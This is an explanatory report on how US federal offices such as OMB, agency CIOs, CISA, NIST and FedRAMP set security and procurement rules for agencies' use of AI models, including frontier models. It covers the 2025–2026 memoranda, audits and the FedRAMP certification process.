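# How the US government sets security rules for frontier AI models before agencies use them

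## Who decides which AI models federal agencies may use

Several offices write the rules that US federal agencies follow when they buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and issues management policy to the rest of the executive branch, sets general policy on technology and its security. Agencies choose their own products within that policy, and their own officials sign the contracts and are accountable for the risk. None of the main statutes on federal technology gives one official the job of approving AI models for the whole government, so who decides depends a good deal on the agency and the kind of computer system the model will run in.

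The hardest cases involve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model leaves this class when better ones appear. Congress passed the main statutes between 1974 and 2014, before such models existed, and the statutes treat them like any other information technology. Executive Order 14409 adds a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

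"Security" can mean three different things when an agency takes on a model like this:

- Protecting government data, so that outsiders cannot read or alter what staff type into the model and what comes back.
- Protecting the model itself from theft or tampering. A model's abilities sit in a large file of numbers, its weights, and whoever copies that file can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
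- Limiting what the model can help an attacker do, for instance by finding flaws in other people's software.

The legal definition of information security fits government data best. The U.S. Code defines it as protecting information and information systems to preserve their integrity, confidentiality and availability. The resulting duties cover what an agency holds and what a contractor holds or runs for it. Tampering with a model inside such a system would plausibly count as a breach of integrity. A developer's master copy on its own servers would usually not be covered, and the definition barely addresses the help a model might give to attackers elsewhere. That gap matters for a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at breaking into computer networks and which agencies sought to use in 2026.

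### What OMB can order

OMB's security powers come from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Its provisions in the U.S. Code require the OMB director to oversee agencies' security policies and practices, and to make each agency match its protections to the harm a breach would cause. A broader provision in the U.S. Code (2024) makes the director responsible for government-wide policy on privacy and information technology. These are powers to set general policy, and an agency that ignores the policy breaks no contract and faces no fine, so enforcement depends mostly on funding.

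The enforcement clause of the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 lets the OMB director recommend a smaller technology budget for an agency or reduce its apportionments, the instalments in which OMB releases money that Congress has appropriated. The director can also name an outside "executive agent" to handle the agency's technology contracting. Cutting a department's technology budget over one doubtful chatbot would be disproportionate, so the threat of using these powers probably matters more than their use.

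Under a related provision of the U.S. Code, a major technology investment rated high-risk for four quarters in a row must go through a review. If it is still rated high-risk a year after the review, OMB must refuse further development money. But the agency's own chief information officer assigns the rating and ends the freeze by finding that the agency has dealt with the causes. The Department of Defense is exempt from the freeze.

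OMB also houses the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, whose administrator can set buying policy for the whole executive branch. That policy takes effect through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for government purchases. If Defense, NASA and the General Services Administration cannot agree on a government-wide rule, the administrator writes it. With the OMB director's agreement, the administrator can also strike down an agency's procurement rule that conflicts with government-wide policy. Under the same part of the U.S. Code, the administrator's authority does not extend to interfering with an agency's decision about which specific products it needs or with the award of a particular contract. The office can therefore write a security term for every federal AI purchase, but it cannot use that authority to choose between Claude and GPT for the Department of Labor.

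### The federal CIO

The federal chief information officer, or federal CIO, leads technology policy inside OMB. The U.S. Code calls the post Administrator of the Office of Electronic Government, and the president fills it without a Senate vote. Most of the duties are to assist the OMB director, advise, recommend and coordinate. The duty closest to a power of command is to provide "overall leadership and direction" on electronic government, but it also falls under a general instruction to assist the director. The federal CIO leads the work of the Chief Information Officers Council, where agency technology chiefs meet, but OMB's deputy director for management chairs the council.

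A federal CIO who wants agencies to stop using a model must persuade either the OMB director to issue a policy or the agencies themselves. Greg Barbaccia, who held the post from January 2025, described the job mainly as persuasion. "I work for the agency CIOs," he said in July 2026 (MeriTalk, *Federal CIO Reflects on Tenure, Calls for Congressional Tech Reforms*), and he said his value to government was in making their work easier, "not dictating things". The statute is consistent with his account, though an outgoing official has reason to describe his own style favorably.

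Barbaccia was also the federal chief AI officer. MeriTalk's *Federal CIO Greg Barbaccia Stepping Down* reported that OMB had confirmed his departure, with a last day of 31 August 2026. A month later, FedScoop's *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO, sources say* cited several unnamed sources who identified Farmer, the Environmental Protection Agency's CIO, as the White House's choice to succeed him. ExecutiveGov's *Carter Farmer in Line to Succeed Barbaccia as Federal CIO* noted that Thomas Flagg, the deputy federal CIO, was reportedly the default acting official in the meantime.

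### Agency CIOs and chief AI officers

An agency CIO can veto particular purchases, which the federal CIO cannot do. The Clinger-Cohen Act requires the agency CIO to advise the agency head on buying technology. Under the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 (FITARA), a large civilian department or agency also may not sign a contract for information technology until its CIO has reviewed and approved it. The CIO can delegate approval only for smaller investments, and only to someone who reports directly to the CIO. An agency may instead run approvals through a committee, provided the CIO participates fully.

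FITARA's approval rule is the closest the statutes come to a yes-or-no decision on an AI service, but it applies to contracts rather than models. One approved contract for a cloud platform may include several models, and a developer may replace the model behind a service while the contract stays the same. The rule also excludes the Department of Defense and any technology funded entirely by intelligence budgets.

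The chief AI officer is a newer position than the CIO. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, OMB told agencies to appoint one and set up an AI governance board, according to the summary in Digital Government Hub's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB could change the officer's duties under the memorandum by issuing another one, but only a new law could remove the CIO's approval power, which comes from Congress. The Federation of American Scientists calls the memorandum's approach a "more flexible, agency-driven model" than the Biden administration's guidance. The group had earlier found that agencies and vendors struggled to combine AI guidance with the ordinary procurement rules, particularly in deciding when during a purchase to assess the risks.

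### The other offices

Five other bodies supply pieces that OMB does not:

- The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies can use, and writes clauses for them.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Congress created it in 2021 as the president's principal adviser on the subject.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues security directives that civilian agencies must obey.
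- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the technical standards for federal systems. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which does signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models count as covered frontier models.

NIST's standards bind agencies only after the Secretary of Commerce prescribes them. The Secretary must make a standard compulsory if it sets minimum security requirements. The president can reject or change a standard, but must give public notice and cannot delegate that power. An agency head may set stricter standards than Commerce does, so two agencies can lawfully reach different decisions about the same product.

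### Civilian systems and national security systems

The rules described so far cover the civilian side of government, while national security systems fall under a separate regime. These include systems used for intelligence work, national security cryptology, weapons or the command of military forces, and other systems critical to military or intelligence missions. Any system under special procedures for classified information also qualifies. Payroll, logistics and similar office systems do not qualify just because a military mission depends on them.

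Most of OMB's security authority does not extend to national security systems. OMB still oversees compliance with FISMA and reports to Congress each year, but it does not set security policy for these systems. Under the U.S. Code, the head of an agency that runs one must follow standards issued at the president's direction. For the intelligence agencies, the National Manager for National Security Systems, a role presidents have given to the director of the NSA, sets minimum requirements and reviews them at least every two years. The head of an intelligence agency can exempt a system, but only under procedures that the National Manager writes, and Congress's intelligence committees receive a yearly list of the exemptions and the reasons for them.

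FISMA also puts the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, instead of OMB, in charge of policy for sensitive military and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission. This applies whether or not the systems meet the definition of a national security system.

The second of those officials, Jay Clayton, has gathered several AI and cyber roles. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) reported that a task force under Clayton would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. In November, a White House official said Clayton would also act as national cyber director until the Senate confirms the president's choice, Kirsten Davies (MeriTalk, *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). Neither role gives Clayton OMB's civilian powers. But Clayton,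 who has delegated authority over sensitive intelligence systems, now also leads the office that coordinates cyber policy for the whole government, which may blur a fairly sharp line that Congress drew.

Whether the civilian or national security rules apply depends on the system in which a model is used, so the same model can be subject to both. A model that helps Pentagon staff with leave requests would normally come under the civilian rules, but the national security rules apply if it is used on intercepted communications. OMB's AI memoranda exclude national security systems, as did President Trump's 2020 order on AI in government.

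### Five instruments and whom they bind

Officials can act on AI security through five kinds of document, and these differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it reaches a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies; private firms only where a statute gives the president power over them | Usually through what agencies do next |
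| OMB memorandum | OMB | Agencies within its scope | Through a contract |
| CISA directive | Homeland Security, through CISA | Civilian agencies | Through changes agencies make to their systems |
| Procurement regulation or clause | The procurement policy office and the main buying agencies; GSA for its own contracts | Agencies when they buy; contractors once they sign | Directly, as a contract term |
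| Voluntary agreement | Government and company together | Neither side by force of regulation | By the company's consent |

The rules for agencies' use of AI often begin with an executive order. The White House presented OMB's two AI memoranda of April 2025, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on buying, as carrying out an earlier order from President Trump. Such orders usually include a clause denying outsiders any right to enforce them in court. The 2020 order on AI has one, so neither a developer nor a member of the public could have relied on the order to sue an agency for ignoring its principles.

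CISA's directives are faster and more specific than OMB's policy. FISMA gives the power to issue them to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through CISA. A binding operational directive tells agencies to deal with a known or suspected security risk, and OMB can revise or repeal one that departs from its policies. Homeland Security need not warn any private company beforehand. The Secretary can issue an emergency directive only in response to a substantial threat to an agency's information security. The directive can order the agency to take any lawful action on the operation of a system, including one a contractor runs for it, but it must use the least intrusive means available and last no longer than necessary. Under that wording, an emergency directive could presumably make agencies disconnect a compromised AI service within days, although the developer could still sell the service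 to everyone else.

An OMB memorandum binds agencies directly, but it reaches a developer only when an agency writes the requirement into a contract. One example is memorandum M-26-10 of 31 March 2026, on oversight of federal technology. Mitchell Baker (2026), in *OMB Issues New Policy On Federal IT Transparency And Acquisition Oversight*, explains that it orders agency CIOs outside Defense to send OMB monthly reports, from May to October 2026, on the technology contracts they approve. OMB could require those reports itself, but it had to go through the agencies to get vendors' data on prices and on how much agencies use what they buy. It told agencies to request the data from current and future vendors, and to put disclosure terms into new solicitations and contracts.

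An agency may therefore only request terms from a company with an older contract that it would require of a new bidder. GSA is to share sample language, but Mitchell Baker expects that agencies may still word the terms differently. An OMB security requirement for AI models would go through the same process, so a developer could face several versions of it and could negotiate each one before signing.

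## What the Office of Management and Budget's memoranda require

Four OMB memoranda matter most when a civilian agency adopts an AI model: M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, both from April 2025; M-26-04 on bias in language models; and M-26-10 on technology contracts and prices. For national security systems, OMB encourages agencies to follow M-26-04 and the pricing rules where practicable, but does not require them to.

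### What changed from 2024

The April 2025 memoranda replaced two from the Biden administration, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes this as a move away from the previous administration's "risk-averse approach". According to Engadget's *White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use of 'American AI'*, OMB dropped reporting requirements on AI purchases that the administration considered burdensome. Agencies would also account for AI much as they do for other technology, without extra layers of approval. They kept their chief AI officers, whose role changed from ensuring that agencies used AI responsibly to being mainly "change agents and AI advocates". The National Law Review also counted a strong preference for American-made AI among the main differences.

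The safeguards changed less than the announcement suggests. In FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, said OMB had kept a significant number of the earlier risk practices and that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reaches a similar conclusion.

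### Using AI: M-25-21

The heaviest duties in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI. A use of AI is high-impact when the output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and similar programs
- access to critical government resources or services
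- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

AI counts as high-impact based on how it is used, so the same chatbot can be high-impact when it assesses asylum applicants but not when it drafts a newsletter. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets benefits. An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining to the chief AI officer in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that finding at any time and must show it to OMB on request, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

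For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment, with expected real-world results in mind.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights.
3. Monitor performance and security after deployment.
4. Train the people who operate the AI.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
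6. Give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the impact assessment, and then an official signs to accept the risk. OMB does not approve the use. It wants agencies to make the decision at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose the official responsible for the results the AI is meant to deliver. That official understands the work but also has a reason to want the tool. The signature does not replace the authorization to operate, which is an agency official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a computer system.

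OMB allows two exceptions to the seven practices. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must tell OMB within 30 days of granting one. Agencies publish summaries of their waivers, and all except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

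### The argument over "a principal basis"

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told other agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually is not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM argued that the AI output is generally no longer a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, because that review supplies the justification. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Anex-Ries replied that a tool that summarizes candidates and recommends some of them can strongly affect who gets the job without being subject to the safeguards.

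The wording of M-25-21 partly supports both of them. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening, and a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But OMB also accepts, in a footnote, that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the outcome. OPM's reading is therefore defensible under the text, but it depends on officials doing a real independent review, which seems optimistic when the AI has already summarized every applicant for them. OMB added to the confusion in M-25-22, where a footnote paraphrases the definition as "the primary basis". That is a narrower test, since a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one.

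### Which agencies complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the seven practices to their high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor had one high-impact use and said it was not out of compliance. NASA also had one and said the right guardrails were in place, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review.

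The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

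Some agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These decisions may be right, because a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision. But each agency classifies its own tools, and the seven practices do not apply to a reclassified tool. Waivers were rare. Energy reported one for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but it had also labeled that tool not high-impact, so it is unclear why the tool needed a waiver.

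All of this is based on agencies' own reports. A completed inventory field shows that an agency claims to have tested a system, but it gives little information about how good the test was.

### Buying AI: M-25-22

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers every stage of a purchase, from planning to the end of the contract. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts if an agency later uses an option to extend them.

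The exemptions are fairly broad. They apply to intelligence agencies, AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, and common commercial products with AI embedded in them. For the last exemption, an agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes besides AI. A word processor that corrects spelling with AI is exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI features probably is not. A general-purpose chatbot would almost certainly not be exempt, since AI is the whole product.

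The agency starts by assembling a team with expertise in fields such as security, privacy, law and contracting. The team lists the likely risks and makes a first estimate of whether the system will have high-impact uses. It then researches the market and, where practicable, has products demonstrated in conditions close to those on the agency's network. When practicable, the agency must tell bidders if it expects a high-impact use, because they will have to supply information for the impact assessment. Before choosing a winner, the agency must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable".

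The strictest required contract term permanently prohibits the vendor from using non-public agency data, or outputs produced from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The vendor may collect and keep agency information only when reasonably necessary for the contract. The contract must also set out who owns what, which matters most when a vendor adapts a model with the agency's data.

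Other terms protect the agency against lock-in, where switching to another supplier becomes too expensive. They can require the vendor to provide data and models in portable formats, make its pricing transparent, give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, and share knowledge with the agency.

The agency must also be able to monitor the system regularly, for instance every quarter. When it runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not have access to. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time. The agency may instead let the vendor do the testing "when most appropriate", provided that the agency oversees the testing closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

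The rules on updates are weaker, which is a problem for frontier models because developers replace them often. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies "should consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. If an agency does neither, the vendor could replace the model behind a service with a much more capable one, and the agency would have no contractual right to a warning.

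M-25-22 sets a policy of maximizing the use of AI products "developed and produced in the United States", as far as the law allows. OMB gives no test for what counts as American, so it is unclear whether a service that runs a Chinese open-weight model on servers in Virginia would qualify.

Once the contract is in place, the system needs an authorization to operate before the agency deploys it. After deployment, the agency should periodically check whether the AI is worth its cost and risk. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the AI. When a contract is ending, the agency and the vendor work out how to hand over data and anything derived from it.

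### What the auditors found

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. All 44 contracts and agreements that it analyzed in depth predate M-25-22, so the audit is better evidence of the problems OMB was trying to solve than of compliance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share a damage-assessment tool's output with state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights. For a second tool, the agency used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the vendor to do testing after the award. The General Services Administration got a chatbot it had not requested because the vendor added it to maintenance software.

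GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, even though OMB wanted agencies to share what they learn through a common repository. All four agreed to change their policies.

In a separate audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO checked OMB's AI guidance against ten privacy challenges raised by a panel of experts. The guidance fully addressed only two: the skills of federal staff and the difficulty of protecting privacy at scale. It also did not specify the known privacy risks that agencies should consider, such as AI identifying people in supposedly anonymous data. GAO recommended that OMB update the guidance or help agencies share solutions. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

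### "Unbiased AI": M-26-04

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told OMB to write guidance for agencies. That guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, is dated 11 December 2025 and applies to every large language model an agency buys, whatever the intended use. Models under a free open-source license are exempt, but agencies should still look into them before use.

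The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. OMB recognizes that the principles will matter more for some uses than others, and expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

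Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out permitted and forbidden uses
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product and what risks it found
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for enhanced disclosures about training steps that affect accuracy, system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives alongside the user's question), content filters and the results of bias tests. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. OMB advises agencies, where practicable, to avoid demanding sensitive technical data "such as specific model weights". This protects trade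 secrets and keeps agencies from holding copies of the weights that somebody could steal.

Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A single slanted answer would not justify termination, since the vendor gets a chance to fix the problem first. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance prohibits no particular model and only requires information about it. That is true of the decision to buy, but a vendor could still lose its contract later under the termination clause.

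New solicitations had to carry the terms immediately. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Pentagon issued templates for its buyers in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its issue, unless the OMB director extends it.

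### An example: a reseller's chatbot

Suppose a company sells the Department of Labor a chatbot that answers the public's questions about benefits. The chatbot runs on another developer's model, and the seller has added its own system prompt and a filter that blocks some topics. M-26-04 does not set a fixed division of duties between the two companies, but it is fairly easy to work out which company would have each piece of information.

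| What the department wants | Who would normally have it | When the department asks |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Developer | Always |
| Model, system or data card | Developer | Always |
| User guides | Either company | Always |
| Contact for complaints about outputs | Reseller | Always |
| Training steps, bias tests and any training abroad | Developer | If it needs more assurance |
| The added system prompt and filter | Reseller | If it needs more assurance |

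The department has a contract only with the reseller, so the reseller must hand over the developer's documents as well as its own. The reseller can probably download the use policy and model card from the developer's website, but unpublished bias tests are harder to get. OMB concedes that how much an agency can learn this way depends on the developer's "willingness" to cooperate through the reseller.

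If the developer refuses, the department can reject the bid. If the problem appears after the award, the department may be able to terminate the reseller's contract, but M-26-04 gives it no way to compel the developer. If the developer had sold the chatbot directly, it would have had to provide the four basic items itself, along with any enhanced disclosures in the contract. The department has some reason to ask for enhanced disclosures here, because OMB suggests that public-facing models may need more documentation.

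### Contracts and prices: M-26-10

In February 2026, Barbaccia told agency CIOs that OMB was working to give them "ultimate decision-making authority" over technology purchases, according to Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* (2026). The finished policy, OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), is more modest, restating the approval power that CIOs already had by law and adding reporting. In *Cutting the Waste*, a post on the federal councils' website, Barbaccia said that the policy "reinvigorates their legal obligation".

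The monthly reports can omit AI contracts and details about the models agencies use. A CIO must report every technology contract that the CIO personally approves. If a delegate approved the contract, the CIO reports it only when it directly supports digital services for the public. A delegate-approved contract for a staff coding assistant, for example, would not appear. The memorandum also does not require the name or version of any model, so a report might show that an agency had bought a cloud AI platform but not which models staff could use on it. OMB could extend the reports past October 2026.

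The pricing rules have no end date, and the disclosure terms in new contracts may not limit how agencies share the data with one another. Sharing could help a small agency find out that a larger one pays half as much for the same AI chatbot, but it does not directly improve security.

### Dangerous capabilities

The four memoranda contain very little about what a model could help someone do outside the agency's intended use, such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. None uses the term "frontier model" or requires agencies to have models tested for such abilities.

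M-25-21 comes closest to addressing dangerous model capabilities. Its list of presumed high-impact uses includes cyber intrusions by law enforcement, "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack or active defense" that could cause significant injury, and the "design, development, or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents". But these are all things an agency itself might use AI to do. If an agency used Anthropic's Mythos to summarize public comments on a regulation, the model's skill at breaking into networks would not make that use high-impact. Using it to find flaws in the agency's own systems might qualify, but only if the output became a principal basis for decisions affecting critical infrastructure or sensitive information.

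Near the end of M-25-21, OMB lists factors that can create risk, including AI output that can "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions". This describes misuse of a frontier model well, but OMB attaches no separate duty to it. The seven practices apply only to high-impact uses, so an agency with no such uses would have nothing to do under them, even if its model gave dangerous help to anyone who asked.

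The buying rules contain even less about dangerous abilities. Under M-25-22, evaluations are meant to show that a system is "fit for purpose", but a model that is excellent at answering benefits questions can also be very good at writing malware. M-26-04 mentions red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but only as protection against bias. OMB does not tell agencies to mark a model down for dangerous abilities, though they have one indirect way to do so. The model cards they must request often include the risks that the developer found, and OMB allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly in judging bids if they put the relevant factors in the solicitation.

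OMB does not seem to have filled this gap since. On 9 July 2026 the White House list of OMB memoranda ran up to M-26-15, on encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and no title after M-26-04 mentioned AI, agents or frontier models. M-26-05, from January 2026, covers software and hardware security more generally. OPM and the Pentagon were still applying M-25-21 and M-26-04 when they wrote their hiring advice in August and templates in October, respectively.

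### Vendors as their own assessors

Much of what an agency knows about a model comes from the company that wants to sell it. Under M-26-04, the agency relies on the developer's model card and, if it asks for them, the vendor's own bias tests. M-25-22 lets the vendor run evaluations in place of the agency. Under M-25-21, an agency that cannot access the model may send its test data to the vendor and accept the vendor's results. The obvious criticism is that vendors are assessing themselves, with a financial stake in the results and considerable freedom to choose tests that make their models look good.

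Sending test questions to the vendor also fits badly with OMB's other advice. M-25-22 says that vendors should not have access to the data used for independent evaluations, and M-25-21 warns agencies about vendors training on test data. Once a vendor has an agency's questions, the agency can't be sure that the next version of the model wasn't trained on them. M-25-21 also allows agencies to question the service themselves and observe the answers, which seems clearly better for a chatbot, since asking it questions is easy.

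OMB had reasons for keeping its demands light. When the 2025 memoranda came out, Barbaccia blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", according to the White House. In the February 2026 memo obtained by Federal News Network, Barbaccia also suspected that some eligibility requirements, such as certifications, shut out new companies. GAO's interviews support the complaint about speed. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract could take two years to award, by which time the product was no longer innovative.

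But all five agencies in that audit told GAO they had trouble accessing technical experts. That shortage explains why an agency would let the vendor do the testing, but it also means the agency may struggle to notice when the vendor has done it badly.

I find OMB's case persuasive for most purchases, where the main danger is that the agency wastes money on a tool that works poorly. The case is much weaker for a model that could help someone attack other people's computers, because the harm would spread beyond the agency that bought it. Only a few companies make such models, so OMB could require independent testing for them without adding paperwork for most small vendors.

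## How an AI service gets security approval before an agency uses it

A commercial chatbot needs two security approvals before an agency's staff can use it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Each agency then decides, through its own authorization to operate, whether to accept the risk of using that service. This process is older than OMB's AI memoranda and mostly separate from them.

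People inside and outside government have often confused the two. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many of them took a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted a service's risk. FedRAMP therefore renamed its own approval "FedRAMP certification" in mid-2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. Vendors and journalists still use the old name.

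### From the developer to the employee's screen

Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to help its staff draft letters and summarize internal documents.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security categorization | The agency | The harm that a leak, alteration or outage would do |
| Choice of controls | The agency for its own system, FedRAMP for the cloud service | NIST's catalogue of safeguards |
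| Outside assessment | Nobody yet; an independent assessor reports its findings | The provider's settings, records and processes |
| FedRAMP certification | FedRAMP, with a sponsoring agency on the older route | The assessment and the provider's account of its security decisions |
| Authorization to operate | A senior agency official | The certification package and the agency's planned use |
| Monitoring | The agency and FedRAMP | Regular reports, notices of changes and known weaknesses |

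The categories are low, moderate and high, for limited, serious and severe harm. A chatbot that only summarizes public documents might be low, but it would probably be moderate if staff gave it personnel files. The category depends on the agency's information, so a model's skill at hacking does not affect it.

The category determines which controls the agency starts from in NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. A control is a specific safeguard, such as keeping a log of who opened a file. The agency can't put most of these controls in place on a developer's servers itself, so it needs FedRAMP. Until 2026, FedRAMP also labeled services Low, Moderate or High. It now uses classes A to D to avoid confusion with the agency's rating of its own system. Class A is the entry level, and agencies should not rely on it for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class.

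Even when FedRAMP has certified a service, an agency must make its own decision about whether to authorize it. Under the agency-use rules from FedRAMP (2026), the agency must complete an authorization to operate, configure the service using the provider's security guide and send FedRAMP a copy of the authorization letter. It may not demand security material beyond what FedRAMP requires unless the agency head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP.

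That restriction saves vendors from answering dozens of slightly different questionnaires. It also makes it harder for a cautious agency to get more information, for example the results of attempts to manipulate the model. The rule's heading refers to security requirements, so the rule presumably doesn't cover the model cards that agencies must request under OMB's guidance on bias.

After approval, the provider reports every three months. FedRAMP recommends that the agency review each report but does not require it. Providers must also continually find and fix weaknesses. Many older services still relied on monthly scans for known flaws. After CISA issued a binding directive, BOD 26-04, FedRAMP judged these scans insufficient. FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but concluded that CISA would not accept such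 a slow change.

OMB has more influence over security approval than over most purchases, because its memorandum M-24-15 sets the policy that FedRAMP carries out. For part of 2026, Barbaccia, then OMB's federal CIO, also had authority over FedRAMP that the CIO post does not carry. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) reported in February that Barbaccia would also become acting director of the GSA unit to which FedRAMP's director reports.

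### The faster route

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025 to replace the older route, Rev5, which relies heavily on long written security plans. Under 20x, the provider shows that it meets a set of "Key Security Indicators", short statements of outcomes such as securely managing user accounts. The provider produces much of the evidence automatically, and assessors read the documents and also check whether the processes work. A provider no longer needs an agency to sponsor it, a change that GSA (2025) expected would help agencies get AI services sooner.

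FedRAMP reduced the number of indicators from 60 to 46, mostly by reorganizing requirements rather than removing them (*Changelog*, 2026). Ten indicators became ordinary rules, four on training merged into one, and one on phishing-resistant logins became part of a broader indicator. More than 150 other rules also apply.

The bigger change is that FedRAMP now largely expects providers to define and justify their own methods, as Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* notes. This suits a company whose systems change weekly, but the result then depends more on how hard the assessor and FedRAMP question the provider's reasoning.

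FedRAMP 20x stopped being a pilot on 25 June 2026, according to the agency's *Propelling Change* (2026). Applications for classes B and C opened on 31 August. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

AI services got priority before any of this was final. From 18 August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) gave it to chatbots for routine use by federal workers, on the recommendation of its own board and the CIO Council. To qualify, a service needed:

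- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the CIO Council
- a place on GSA's main purchasing schedule
- business features such as single sign-on and access based on a user's role
- a guarantee that whatever a model learned from a customer's data would stay with that customer unless the customer agreed otherwise
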